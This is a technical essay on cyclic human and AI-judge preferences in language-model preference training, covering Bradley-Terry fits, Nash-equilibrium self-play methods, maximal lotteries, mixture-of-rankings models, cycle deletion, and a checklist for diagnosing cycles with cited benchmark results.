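| Source of the results | Ranking | Two overlapping cycles | Dominated cycle |
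|---|---|---|---|
| Random points on a circle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Single votes on an evenly spaced ranking | 72% | 10% | 18% |

The last row assumes Bradley-Terry scores one point apart. Noise of this kind favours dominated cycles because small upsets are more likely than large ones. If A, B, C and D are ranked from best to worst and a single result goes the wrong way, an upset between neighbours only changes the ranking. A win for C over A creates a cycle whose members all beat D, and a win for D over B creates a cycle whose members all lose to A. Only a win for D over A, the least likely upset, creates two overlapping cycles.

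The most useful figure is therefore the share of dominated cycles among the sets of four that contain any cycle. This share is 65% for the noisy ranking, 40% for coin flips and zero for a circle. A share far below 40% would be evidence for a circle if the data also contained many more overlapping cycles than votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The second condition is necessary because a plain ranking also has no dominated cycles.

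A few sets would be enough if the majorities were reliable. If every majority were a coin flip, ten independent sets that each contain a cycle would all be free of dominated cycles only 0.6% of the time. The sets should come from different prompts, since sets that share responses also share results. Voting errors can turn an overlapping pair of cycles into a dominated cycle, so each pair of responses needs enough votes to make its winner fairly certain.

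A low share would show that the pooled majorities fit on a circle, but not that any individual's preferences form a cycle, because three groups of people whose rankings start at different points on the same circle would produce the same counts. A high share would mean that a disc model without a separate score cannot reproduce the preferences.

No published study appears to report these counts for human votes on language-model responses. If MT-Bench's missing pairs are spread at random, about 450 of its sets of four responses have votes on all six pairs, which is enough for a first count. But nearly half of those pairs have only one vote, and noise would cause many of the cycles found.

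## What should a language model be trained toward when no response is best?

Even if a developer has enough votes to confirm that A, B and C form a real loop, the language model still has to answer the prompt. Whichever of the three responses it gives, two-thirds of raters would prefer one of the others.

Training on a Bradley-Terry score does not settle which to give, because the fitted score ties all three. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, restate a known solution for training that maximises the average reward with a KL penalty:

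```
trained probability is proportional to: starting probability × e^(score / β)
```

Responses with equal scores are multiplied by the same factor, so they keep their starting proportions. Take a starting model that strongly favours A, and set β to 0.5:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After training | 77.6% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0.2% |

Training has nearly removed D, but A is still seven times as likely as B. In 61% of comparisons, raters would prefer a model that always answers C to the trained model.

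*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) points out that randomness in training will probably break the tie by leaving one option with a slightly higher reward. With β = 0.01, an accidental lead of 0.05 for B multiplies the odds of B over A by e^5, or about 148. The model would then answer B about 21 times as often as A, even though the lead did not come from the raters' judgements.

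### The preference game

An alternative is to drop the score and ask for a model that no other model beats. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set this up as a game between two policies. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability, as a language model does. Each policy draws a response to the same prompt, and a random rater picks the better one. The goal is the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent:

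```
choose π to maximise [ the lowest value of P(π preferred to π') over all π' ]
```

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

We can find it for the four responses. Suppose the opponent answers A, B, C and D with probabilities a, b, c and d. The win rates of the three good responses are

```
A:  1/2 + (b - c)/6 + 0.38d
B:  1/2 + (c - a)/6 + 0.38d
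C:  1/2 + (a - b)/6 + 0.38d
```

An equilibrium policy cannot lose to any response, so none of these three win rates can exceed 1/2. They add up to 3/2 + 1.14d, so d must be zero. The conditions then reduce to b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so a, b and c are equal. The only equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D.

For any set of preferences, some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, as long as the number of possible responses is finite, which a length limit ensures. If you could see your opponent's policy before choosing, you could copy it and win half the time. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that choosing first is no disadvantage when players may randomise, so you can also win at least half the time against an opponent who has seen your policy. This isn't guaranteed without randomising, because an opponent who knows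 you will answer A can answer C, which beats A.

If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that response, so a cycle among the others causes no difficulty.

### Does the equilibrium represent the raters?

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, three types of rater produce a loop of preferences. A tiny change in the mix of raters makes the reward-trained policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium's probabilities shift only slightly.

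This smoothness depends on the loop. With only two responses, the equilibrium always gives the one most raters prefer, so it switches as abruptly as the reward-trained policy when support for the first response falls from 51% to 49%.

The equilibrium guarantees that no rival wins a majority against it, but its probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. In a loop of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the group that ranks A, B, C grows to 40% of raters and the other two groups shrink to 30% each. A now beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. In equilibrium, the model answers A and C 40% of the time each and B only 20%, although the groups that favour B and C are the same size.

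### Maximal lotteries and Fishburn's utility

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery, meaning a set of probabilities that a majority, on average, never rejects in favour of another. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984 and studied them in more detail. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates them.

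Fishburn had also developed a theory of utility for people whose preferences need not be transitive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave each option one number. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility gives each *pair* of options a number φ(X,Y), which changes sign when the two swap places. To compare two lotteries p and q, we average over the pairs they might produce:

```
φ(p,q) = sum over all X and Y of [ p(X) × q(Y) × φ(X,Y) ]
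```

The first lottery is preferred when the sum is positive. If φ(X,Y) is a difference u(X) − u(Y), the sum is the difference in average utility, as in expected utility theory. If φ(X,Y) is the probability of preferring X to Y minus one half, the sum is the payoff in the preference game. A disc model uses the log-odds as φ.

These choices agree when one response beats all others, but can give different probabilities within a loop. In the 40-30-30 example, using log-odds gives B a probability of 19% instead of 20%. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites some authors who keep only the direction of each majority, which would give B one third.

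Maximal lotteries can differ from Bradley-Terry scores even when preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier three-player Elo example, the fitted scores ranked the second player highest, but a maximal lottery always picks the first, who beats both others. So if a model trained on the game outperforms one trained on a score, cycles are only one possible reason.

A maximal lottery is also unaffected by exact copies of a response, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. If we add a copy of A to the loop, the two copies share A's third, and B and C keep theirs. A Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons would put C first, because C now has two opponents it usually beats. This matters because language models can phrase the same answer in many ways.

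### Training by self-play

A standard method called linear programming finds the equilibrium quickly when someone can list all the responses, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so developers approach the equilibrium step by step. Wu and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), repeats these steps:

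1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model estimates how often each response would beat the others. The average estimates its win rate against the current model.
3. Training moves the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one towards η × (win rate − 1/2), where η sets the step size.

The 1/2 stands in for a normalising constant that would be expensive to calculate. With exact training and the true constant, each round is a multiplicative-weights update:

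```
new probability is proportional to: old probability × e^(η × win rate)
```

General Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced with their General Preference Model, replaces the win rate with the average log-odds and η with 1/β. One exact round from the earlier starting model, with a step size of 1, gives:

| Response | Start | Win rate | After SPPO | Average log-odds | After GPO |
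|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 54% | 72.2% | 0.20 | 75.2% |
| B | 10% | 44% | 9.3% | −0.22 | 7.1% |
| C | 10% | 64% | 11.4% | 0.62 | 16.3% |
| D | 10% | 16% | 7.0% | −1.80 | 1.5% |

C grows fastest because it beats A, the most common answer. A also grows at first, as D shrinks. GPO removes D much faster because log-odds have no upper limit, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 1.

### Why the average settles but the latest model may not

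Once D is gone, C keeps growing until it is common enough for B to do well. B's growth then helps A, and the policy keeps cycling through C, B and A.

The policy also drifts outwards when the updates are exact. The win rates of A, B and C always add up to 3/2, so the product of the three multipliers is e^(3η/2). The update then divides each probability by the average multiplier, which is at least e^(η/2) because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. The product a × b × c therefore never rises, and it falls whenever the win rates differ. It is largest at the equilibrium, where all three probabilities are equal, so each round moves the policy further from that point.

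The average of all the policies behaves differently. A policy ties with itself, so its responses win half the time on average, which limits the average multiplier to e^(η/2 + η²/8). If some response X kept beating the successive policies by more than a small margin, its probability would grow faster than this and eventually pass 1, which is impossible. After T rounds,

```
average win rate of X ≤ 1/2 + η/8 + ln(1/p) / (ηT)
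```

where p is X's starting probability. The left side is X's win rate against a mixture that picks one of the past models at random for each prompt. With a suitable step size, the excess over one half is at most √(ln(1/p) / 2T), so it shrinks towards zero. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both prove results of this kind for the average policy.

The guarantee needs many rounds. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a 60% chance, the whole response has a probability p with ln(1/p) of about 102, and bringing its win rate below 55% could take about 20,000 rounds. The experiments below use three to five rounds. Developers also want a single model, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls storing mixtures of all past models impractical.

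Adding a KL penalty to the game makes the latest policy converge. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, does this by training the current policy against a blend of itself and the starting policy. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that, with exact updates, the latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of iterations. The penalty also limits drift from the starting policy, as in ordinary RLHF. *RSPO* (2025) warns that SPPO can move the policy far from its starting point over many iterations.

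But the penalised equilibrium is a compromise with the starting model. For the model that began with 70% A, a penalty of 0.1 per nat of KL gives about 61% A, 8% B and 31% C. In 59% of comparisons, raters would still prefer a model that always answers C over this one. Lowering the penalty to 0.01 gives 34% A, 29% B and 37% C, close to a third each.

### Score first, cycles later

With a score-plus-angle model, a developer can change the balance between its two parts during training. Huang and colleagues propose starting with the score, so that the language model learns general quality before finer tradeoffs. In round t they use

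```
log-odds = (1 + λ/√t) × score part + (1 - λ/√t) × cyclic part
```

They call the method Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization. The changes fade in later rounds, and they prove that the average policy still approaches the equilibrium of the full model. With their preferred setting of λ = 1, the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in round one, 0.29 in round two and 0.42 in round three, when training stops. The weight would not reach 0.9 until round 100.

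To test the order, they tried different values of λ on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. After three rounds, the rate was 41.9% with λ = 1, 40.6% with the fixed full model and 38.7% with λ = −1, which starts with the cyclic part.

The test does not isolate the order, because λ also changes the total weight of each part. Over three rounds, λ = 1 gives the cyclic part a total weight of 0.72, the fixed model gives it 3, and λ = −1 gives it 5.28. The results could mean that learning the score first helps, but they fit equally well with the cyclic part being unhelpful in any order. Running the same three pairs of weights in reverse order would separate the two explanations. The fixed model also had the highest unadjusted win rate, 46.3% against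 44.8% for λ = 1.

### Do the trained models win more often?

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each kind of preference model and found that the General Preference Model gave higher unadjusted AlpacaEval win rates in all 12 comparisons. But its length-controlled rate was lower in ten of them. These are the results after the third round, with Bradley-Terry first in each pair:

| Preference model size and method | Unadjusted win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
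|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

The answers grew longer in every case, so much of the unadjusted gain probably comes from length. Better reward-benchmark accuracy did not prevent this.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own preference models and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. After three rounds of SPPO, the length-controlled rates were:

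| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| General Preference Model | 40.3 | 41.1 |
| Score-plus-angle | 43.0 | 40.6 |
| Score-plus-angle, score first | 44.8 | 41.9 |

The General Preference Model no longer does worse than Bradley-Terry, and the score-plus-angle model has a clear lead only with the smaller base. A win rate near 40% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the score-first version beat Bradley-Terry by 5.9 points with the smaller base and 1.0 with the larger.

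Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo alone also doesn't measure the goal of an equilibrium policy, which is to win at least half the time against any opponent. If GPT-4 Turbo always answered A, the equilibrium policy would beat it only half the time, while a model that always answered C would win two-thirds of the time. A better test would compare each trained model with many opponents, including one trained to beat it, and report its lowest win rate.

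### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Its method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to a prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely.

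Their version uses a General Preference Model with three planes and groups of eight responses. In each plane, it averages a response's disc-model terms against the other seven responses. It normalises these averages within each plane, then adds them across planes. A controller tracks how much each plane contributes to the differences between responses. If one plane begins to dominate, the controller reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

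Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. The unadjusted lead was smaller, at 48.33% to 40.51%, and the new model's answers were shorter. Umer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to having several dimensions, which make it harder for training to exploit one quality at the expense of the rest. That explanation does not require cycles. Their ablations help to separate the possible causes:

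| Version | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 41.92 |
| One plane | 44.21 |
| Two planes | 51.86 |
| Three planes, normalised together | 52.34 |
| Three planes, no controller | 52.84 |
| Three planes, full method | 56.51 |

One plane can already represent the loop among A, B and C, but it beats Bradley-Terry by only 2.3 points. Using three planes instead of one adds another 12.3 points. Separate normalisation accounts for about 4.2 of these, and the controller, which has nothing to balance when there is only one plane, accounts for 3.7. If the two effects add up, about 4.5 points remain for the extra planes themselves. Those planes could represent more complicated cycles, but they could also represent several ordinary rankings.

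The averaging step leaves little room for cycles within a group. Write v for a response's position in one plane, and w for the position of another response. Then

```
average of (v × w) over the other responses = v × (average of w)
```

If responses are evenly spaced around a circle and equally common, they all have the same average and the plane gives no signal. Otherwise, each response gets one number per plane, as it would from several scalar rewards. A cycle can still affect training because these numbers depend on which responses the current model gives. For example, C scores well while A is common. The reported results don't show whether this happened.

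The baseline may also have been easy to beat. Umer and colleagues compared the methods at the third epoch, when GRPO with Bradley-Terry had already passed its peak, and that baseline had no controller to strengthen its KL penalty. Stopping early makes a large difference. Without the controller, the three-plane model scored 55.92% after two epochs, nearly as high as the full method after three. The SPPO and GPO scores are the same as those Zhang and colleagues published, so they do not come from a rerun under matched conditions.

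Training with the control proposed earlier, which keeps the separate planes but cannot form a cycle, would show whether cycles contribute to the gain.

### Should a model answer at random?

Randomising between responses can be unfair, and it makes a system harder to check. Someone who asks the same medical question twice may reasonably expect the same advice, and a company applying a refund policy should not treat identical customers differently. Voting theorists have also met resistance to randomising. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a warning that before anyone uses maximal lotteries, "public opinion must first be consulted, and perhaps educated, on this issue".

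Defenders of the equilibrium can reply that it randomises only when no response beats or ties with every other. If raters agree on the safest medical advice, the model always gives it. Language models usually sample their answers already, and Xiao and colleagues argue that a generative model's goal is a distribution over responses, unlike an election's single winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that when there is a real loop, any fixed choice has to override at least one majority preference. Always answering A gives one group its favourite every time, even though two-thirds of raters prefer C to A.

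This reply is strongest for matters of taste, such as the style of a poem, where variety does little harm. It is weaker where consistency is part of a good answer. Raters who compare single responses never judge consistency, so their votes don't measure how much they value it. A developer can make the model deterministic by always choosing its most likely response, but this loses the equilibrium's guarantee. Among A, B and C, tiny differences in probability would again decide the answer.

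## When is a circular structure needed, and when will something else do?

A loop among A, B and C does not by itself require a circular structure. Three groups of raters with ordinary rankings produced this loop, so a model with one ranking per group explains it just as well. A developer could also score responses separately for each user or criterion, compare every pair directly, or treat the loop as a mistake and delete it. These options need different data and can lead to different answers for the same user.

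### A mixture of rankings

A mixture model assumes that each vote comes from one of several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. The predicted probability is an average over the groups:

```
P(A over B) = sum over groups of [ group's share × P(A over B within the group) ]
```

Three groups that almost always follow their rankings can come as close as you like to the two-thirds loop. More surprisingly, two groups with exactly opposite rankings can also produce a majority cycle if one group is more decisive than the other:

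| | Decisive group, 38% of raters | Hesitant group, 62% of raters | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95% | 27% | 53% |
| B over C | 95% | 27% | 53% |
| C over A | 0.2% | 88% | 55% |

The decisive group ranks the responses A, B, C, with adjacent scores three points apart. The hesitant group, which is larger, ranks them C, B, A, with adjacent scores one point apart. The decisive group's preference for A over B and B over C prevails because the hesitant group is unsure about those pairs. But C beats A overall, because the hesitant group is fairly sure about that pair and the decisive group, already almost certain about the closer pairs, can't become much more certain.

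A mixture can be about as economical as a circle. These are the numbers each model has to fit for nine responses, which make 36 pairs:

| Model | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 8 |
| Two groups with Bradley-Terry scores | 17 |
| Score and one circle | 17 |
| Three groups with Bradley-Terry scores | 26 |
| A separate number for every pair | 36 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pooled results for five or more items are enough to recover both groups' scores, except in rare special cases. Four items are too few, because they make only six pairs and the model has seven unknowns. The theorem assumes the exact probabilities are known, so a developer can't use it to work out how many votes to collect.

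### Testing mixtures on language models

Chawla and colleagues used mixtures to explain the inconsistent choices of language models. To test against a single noisy ranking, as described earlier, they simulated choices from a curve that predicts each result from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. In nearly every pairing of model and task, the real choices were less consistent than the simulated ones. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

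The paper concludes that no single ranking with independent noise can explain such choices, which is slightly more than the test shows. For example, seven items could have Bradley-Terry scores of 6, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The average win rates of the top two differ by 14 percentage points, and the first beats the second 88% of the time. The third item's average win rate is 20 points higher than that of each of the last four, but it beats each of them only 73% of the time. No curve that predicts head-to-head win rates from differences in average win rate can fit both results without falling somewhere, although a single ranking produced them.

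Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, one per group, with some choices in each group made by coin flip. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which gives small groups less weight than large ones. For example, the three groups of Moral Machine respondents differ in size, so they count as 2.57 rankings.

| Rater | Moral Machine | Half-lives of isotopes | Jokes | City populations |
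|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

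Gemma 4 31B's single ranking on the Moral Machine had a correlation of 0.68 with that of the largest human group. When Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives.

However, the mixture does not explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, it found only one ranking, although the first test had found too many violations for a single ranking. OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives had some of the largest excess violations in the study. Either the mixture missed some groups in these cases or the inconsistency has another cause.

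The number of groups is also uncertain. Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and report reliable recovery for up to four rankings, but the simulations listed used one, two, three or five. With five, the recovered scores correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, though recovery was less accurate for the smallest groups. Recovery failed when there were many similar rankings or when coin flips dominated the choices. The counts of 4.89 and 4.86 are the least reliable because they are close to the maximum of five. Every model in the comparison was built from rankings, so the results don't show whether a circle would have predicted the choices better.

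### Can votes tell a circle from a mixture?

Pooled votes sometimes cannot. Suppose each rater belongs to one of the three groups and always follows that group's ranking. Alternatively, suppose all raters share the same circular preferences and independently choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. The pooled results are identical, but the votes of individual raters are not:

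| Result | Three groups | Shared circle |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes for A over B | 67% | 67% |
| A rater gives the same answer twice for one pair | 100% | 56% |
| A rater prefers A to B and B to C | 33% | 44% |
| A rater's votes on the three pairs form a loop | 0% | 33% |

Knowing which votes came from the same person therefore helps a great deal. If ten raters shared a circular preference and each judged all three pairs, there would be only a 1.7% chance that none of them produced a loop. Real groups would also produce some loops by mistake, so measuring each person's noise requires repeated votes.

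Few platforms collect such data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's 240,000 votes in January 2024 came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even a user with three votes will usually have cast them on three different prompts.

Rater identities are not enough to separate the two explanations if a person's ranking changes from one vote to the next. If each vote draws one of the three rankings at random, every row of the table matches the shared circle. The title of *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* suggests that this can happen in people. Chawla and colleagues model a language model the same way, with a new ranking drawn for every choice. Researchers can instead state the criterion for each comparison and see whether the loop disappears.

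Pooled votes can still rule out a mixture of rankings. As in the studies of gambles, the three rates around a loop cannot add up to more than 2 if every vote follows some ranking. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applies the same limit to language models and notes that it is separate from the usual test for majority cycles. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. The majorities form a ranking, but C beats A 45% of the time, so the rates around the loop add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.25, and no mixture of rankings can produce them. The limit also applies to the mixtures of Chawla and colleagues, because noisy Bradley-Terry choices and coin flips are mixtures of rankings. Adding up the rates in their data would test their explanation without fitting any groups.

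Forced choices also make an even split ambiguous, because it could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from people who could not decide and picked at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares anonymous two-way votes with votes that allow raters to abstain. Abstentions give direct evidence of indecision, which a developer might otherwise mistake for a divided population.

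### Separate scores for users or criteria

If the cycle comes from combining different users' preferences, the reward model can take the user as an input. Its scores, r(response, user), then form an ordinary ranking for each user. The same approach works for criteria. If the test cycles of Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had included the criterion for each pair, one score per response for each criterion could have fitted every label.

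Separate scores can also produce better answers than a circle. In the two-thirds loop, the equilibrium policy gives users their favourite a third of the time. A model with access to each user's group can give A to the first group, B to the second and C to the third, so everyone gets their favourite every time.

Personal scores are hard to estimate reliably because new users have no voting history and most existing users have too little. The prompt may not show whether the user wants brevity or detail. If the model has to give everyone the same answer, the groups' preferences must be combined again, and the cycle can return. Separate scores also cannot represent a cycle within one person's judgements on one criterion.

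### Comparing every pair directly

Pairwise models that read both responses together can fit any pattern, but they need a pass for every pair and may prefer a different response when the two swap places. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that Bradley-Terry avoids this because swapping the responses always flips the predicted result. A pairwise model can get the same guarantee by averaging its log-odds over both orders, but this doubles the number of passes, to 9,900 for 100 responses.

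A model that can fit any pattern of preferences needs more comparisons and is more likely to learn noise, because knowing that A beats B and B beats C doesn't constrain its prediction for A against C.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) offers a compromise that combines scores with a short list of three-item loops, each with its own strength. For the four responses, one loop with a strength of 0.693 describes the entire cyclic part, and D needs only a low score. The list is not always unique, because a loop among A, B and C can also be written as a combination of three loops that include D. Singh and Davidov therefore look for the shortest list. The method suits a fixed set of items, but a reward model would also have to work out which loops a new response belongs to.

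### Deleting the cycles

Many developers treat cycles as errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, remove them from an AI judge's feedback before it reaches the language model:

1. The judge compares every pair in a group of responses and can call a tie.
2. A quick sorting method puts the responses in an order that agrees with most of the results.
3. The method deletes every result that contradicts this order.
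4. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

In the four-response example, the method always puts D last. But A, B and C have equal records, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties. If the order is A, B, C, the method deletes C's win over A, and the rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −3 for D. Training would then favour A over C, although two-thirds of raters prefer C. Simple win rates would leave A, B and C tied.

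The measured gains are small. The paper compares the method with using win rates directly, over five training runs each, on the Arena-Hard benchmark:

| Language model | Win rates | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

The ranges are standard deviations between runs, so the first gain is about two standard errors and the second about one. Another reason for caution is that a reward based on the score part of the Hodge decomposition reached 52.5 on the larger model, 0.9 points above win rates. When the judge picks a winner in every pair, those scores are just rescaled win rates, and the training method removes differences of scale, so the gap must come from how ties are handled or from chance.

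Liu, Zhang and colleagues also simulated noisy judgements and found that 85% of the deleted results were errors, compared with about 20% of all results. But every simulation started from one true ranking, so there were no real cycles to delete. They acknowledge that the method may remove valid preferences when responses are good in different ways.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about cleaning. *ELSPR* (2025) removes contradictory judgements from an AI judge's training data and keeps about 80% of the data. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model rankings and instruction tuning, and infers that most cycles are noise. That may be true, but better benchmark results are weak evidence for it, because deleting cycles that reflect real preferences could also raise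 scores on a benchmark that rewards a single ranking.

A judge with a low cycle rate can still be inaccurate. In *Voting with the Graph*, one prompt produced cycles in 2.3% of cases and had an accuracy of 76.8%. Another produced cycles in 6.7% of cases but had an accuracy of 85.7%. The first prompt was more cautious and led to more ties, which left fewer results that could form a cycle.

### Is a cycle a mistake?

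The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar to swap any option for one they prefer. If they start with A, they will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again and three dollars less.

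One reply is that a person who sees the trades coming can stop. If refusing an offer ends the trading, someone who holds C knows that accepting B will lead to A, and they keep C because they prefer it to A. They have then paid one dollar to trade A for C, which they prefer.

Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 2000 that planning ahead does not help against a persistent trader. Suppose the trader will make three offers whatever happens, each time proposing an item the person prefers to the one they hold. The person will accept the last offer. They will also accept the second, because they prefer the item they would end up with to the one they would get by refusing. Accepting the first offer would leave them with A at the end, and refusing it would leave them with B. They prefer A to B, so they accept all three offers and lose three dollars.

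Even if this argument succeeds against an individual, it does not show that anyone in a group with cyclic majorities is irrational. Each of the three groups of raters has a consistent ranking, so nobody can money-pump its members individually. A committee of one person from each group could still vote two to one for every swap and spend its shared money. The problem is deciding each trade by pairwise majority vote. A developer who retrained a model whenever most raters preferred a different answer could make the same mistake, paying for three rounds of training to get back to A.

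Conflicting criteria can do to one person what conflicting rankings do to a committee. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

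X is better than Y on two of the three criteria, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in this direction. The majority preferences formed the same cycle, with X beating Y by 39 votes to 23, Y beating Z by 57 to 5, and Z beating X by 33 to 29.

These students weren't choosing at random, since random choices would have produced cycles in both directions. But their choices don't prove that cyclic preferences are sensible, because someone who counts criteria ignores how large each difference is, and might choose differently after looking at all three partners together. For a reward model, it matters more whether the cycle recurs in fresh votes. If it disappears, it was an error, but a cycle that recurs in the same direction contains information about the raters, even if a developer decides that the model should not follow it.

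### What to check first

Simpler explanations should come first, because they need fewer votes and are easier to use in training. A developer who finds cycles could work through these checks in order:

1. **Noise.** Simulate votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model and see whether the real votes are more cyclic. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, provide a formal test based on how far each pair's average result is from the fitted score gap. The test needs comparisons for all three pairs in an inconsistent triple.

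2. **A different link between scores and probabilities.** Suppose raters share a ranking with scores one point apart but flip a coin a fifth of the time. The cycle sum is then 0.14 instead of zero, and allowing for coin flips fixes the problem. No link can fix a majority cycle. If the majorities do form a ranking, a developer may only need the scores to be in the right order, which Sun and colleagues argue is enough for choosing good responses.

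3. **Rater groups and criteria.** Ask some raters to judge all the pairs among a few responses, repeat some comparisons, and state the criterion. If the loops disappear within groups or criteria, use separate scores.

4. **A score-plus-angle model.** Try this if the same loops remain, and check that it predicts new votes better than the control proposed earlier, which cannot form a cycle.

5. **A general pairwise model.** Use this if it still predicts new votes clearly better than the score-plus-angle model and the gain justifies the extra passes.

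The developer can stop adding complexity to the model once it no longer improves predictions on new votes by more than chance would. Some cyclic patterns may also be too weak to matter. In an example from Singh and Davidov, a loop runs through three items with equally spaced scores, and it overturns the ranking only if its strength is more than twice the gap between neighbouring scores.

### When the quality itself runs in a circle

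A circle is the right first hypothesis when the quality that people judge returns to its starting point. Hue, time of day and position within the octave all do this, and the last is why Shepard's tones can seem to rise for ever. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* distinguishes between cycles caused by mixing different motives in one test and cycles in the underlying values. Its example of the second kind is the five-move game rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock. In the order rock, scissors, lizard, paper, Spock, each move beats the next two, so placing the moves 72° apart on a circle reproduces all ten results under the half-turn rule.

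A circle can also describe the preferences of a group whose members each have a ranking, as in the random-cut model. Suppose people around the world vote on the starting time of a daily online event, and each wants it as soon as possible after waking up. Each person then ranks the times in clock order, starting from when they wake up. If wake-up times are spread evenly around the clock, 3:00 beats 9:00, 9:00 beats 15:00, 15:00 beats 21:00, and 21:00 beats 3:00, each by three to one. A single score per starting time cannot represent these votes, but a single angle can. If the system knows each person's wake-up time, separate scores for each person would be more useful, unless everyone has to attend the same event.

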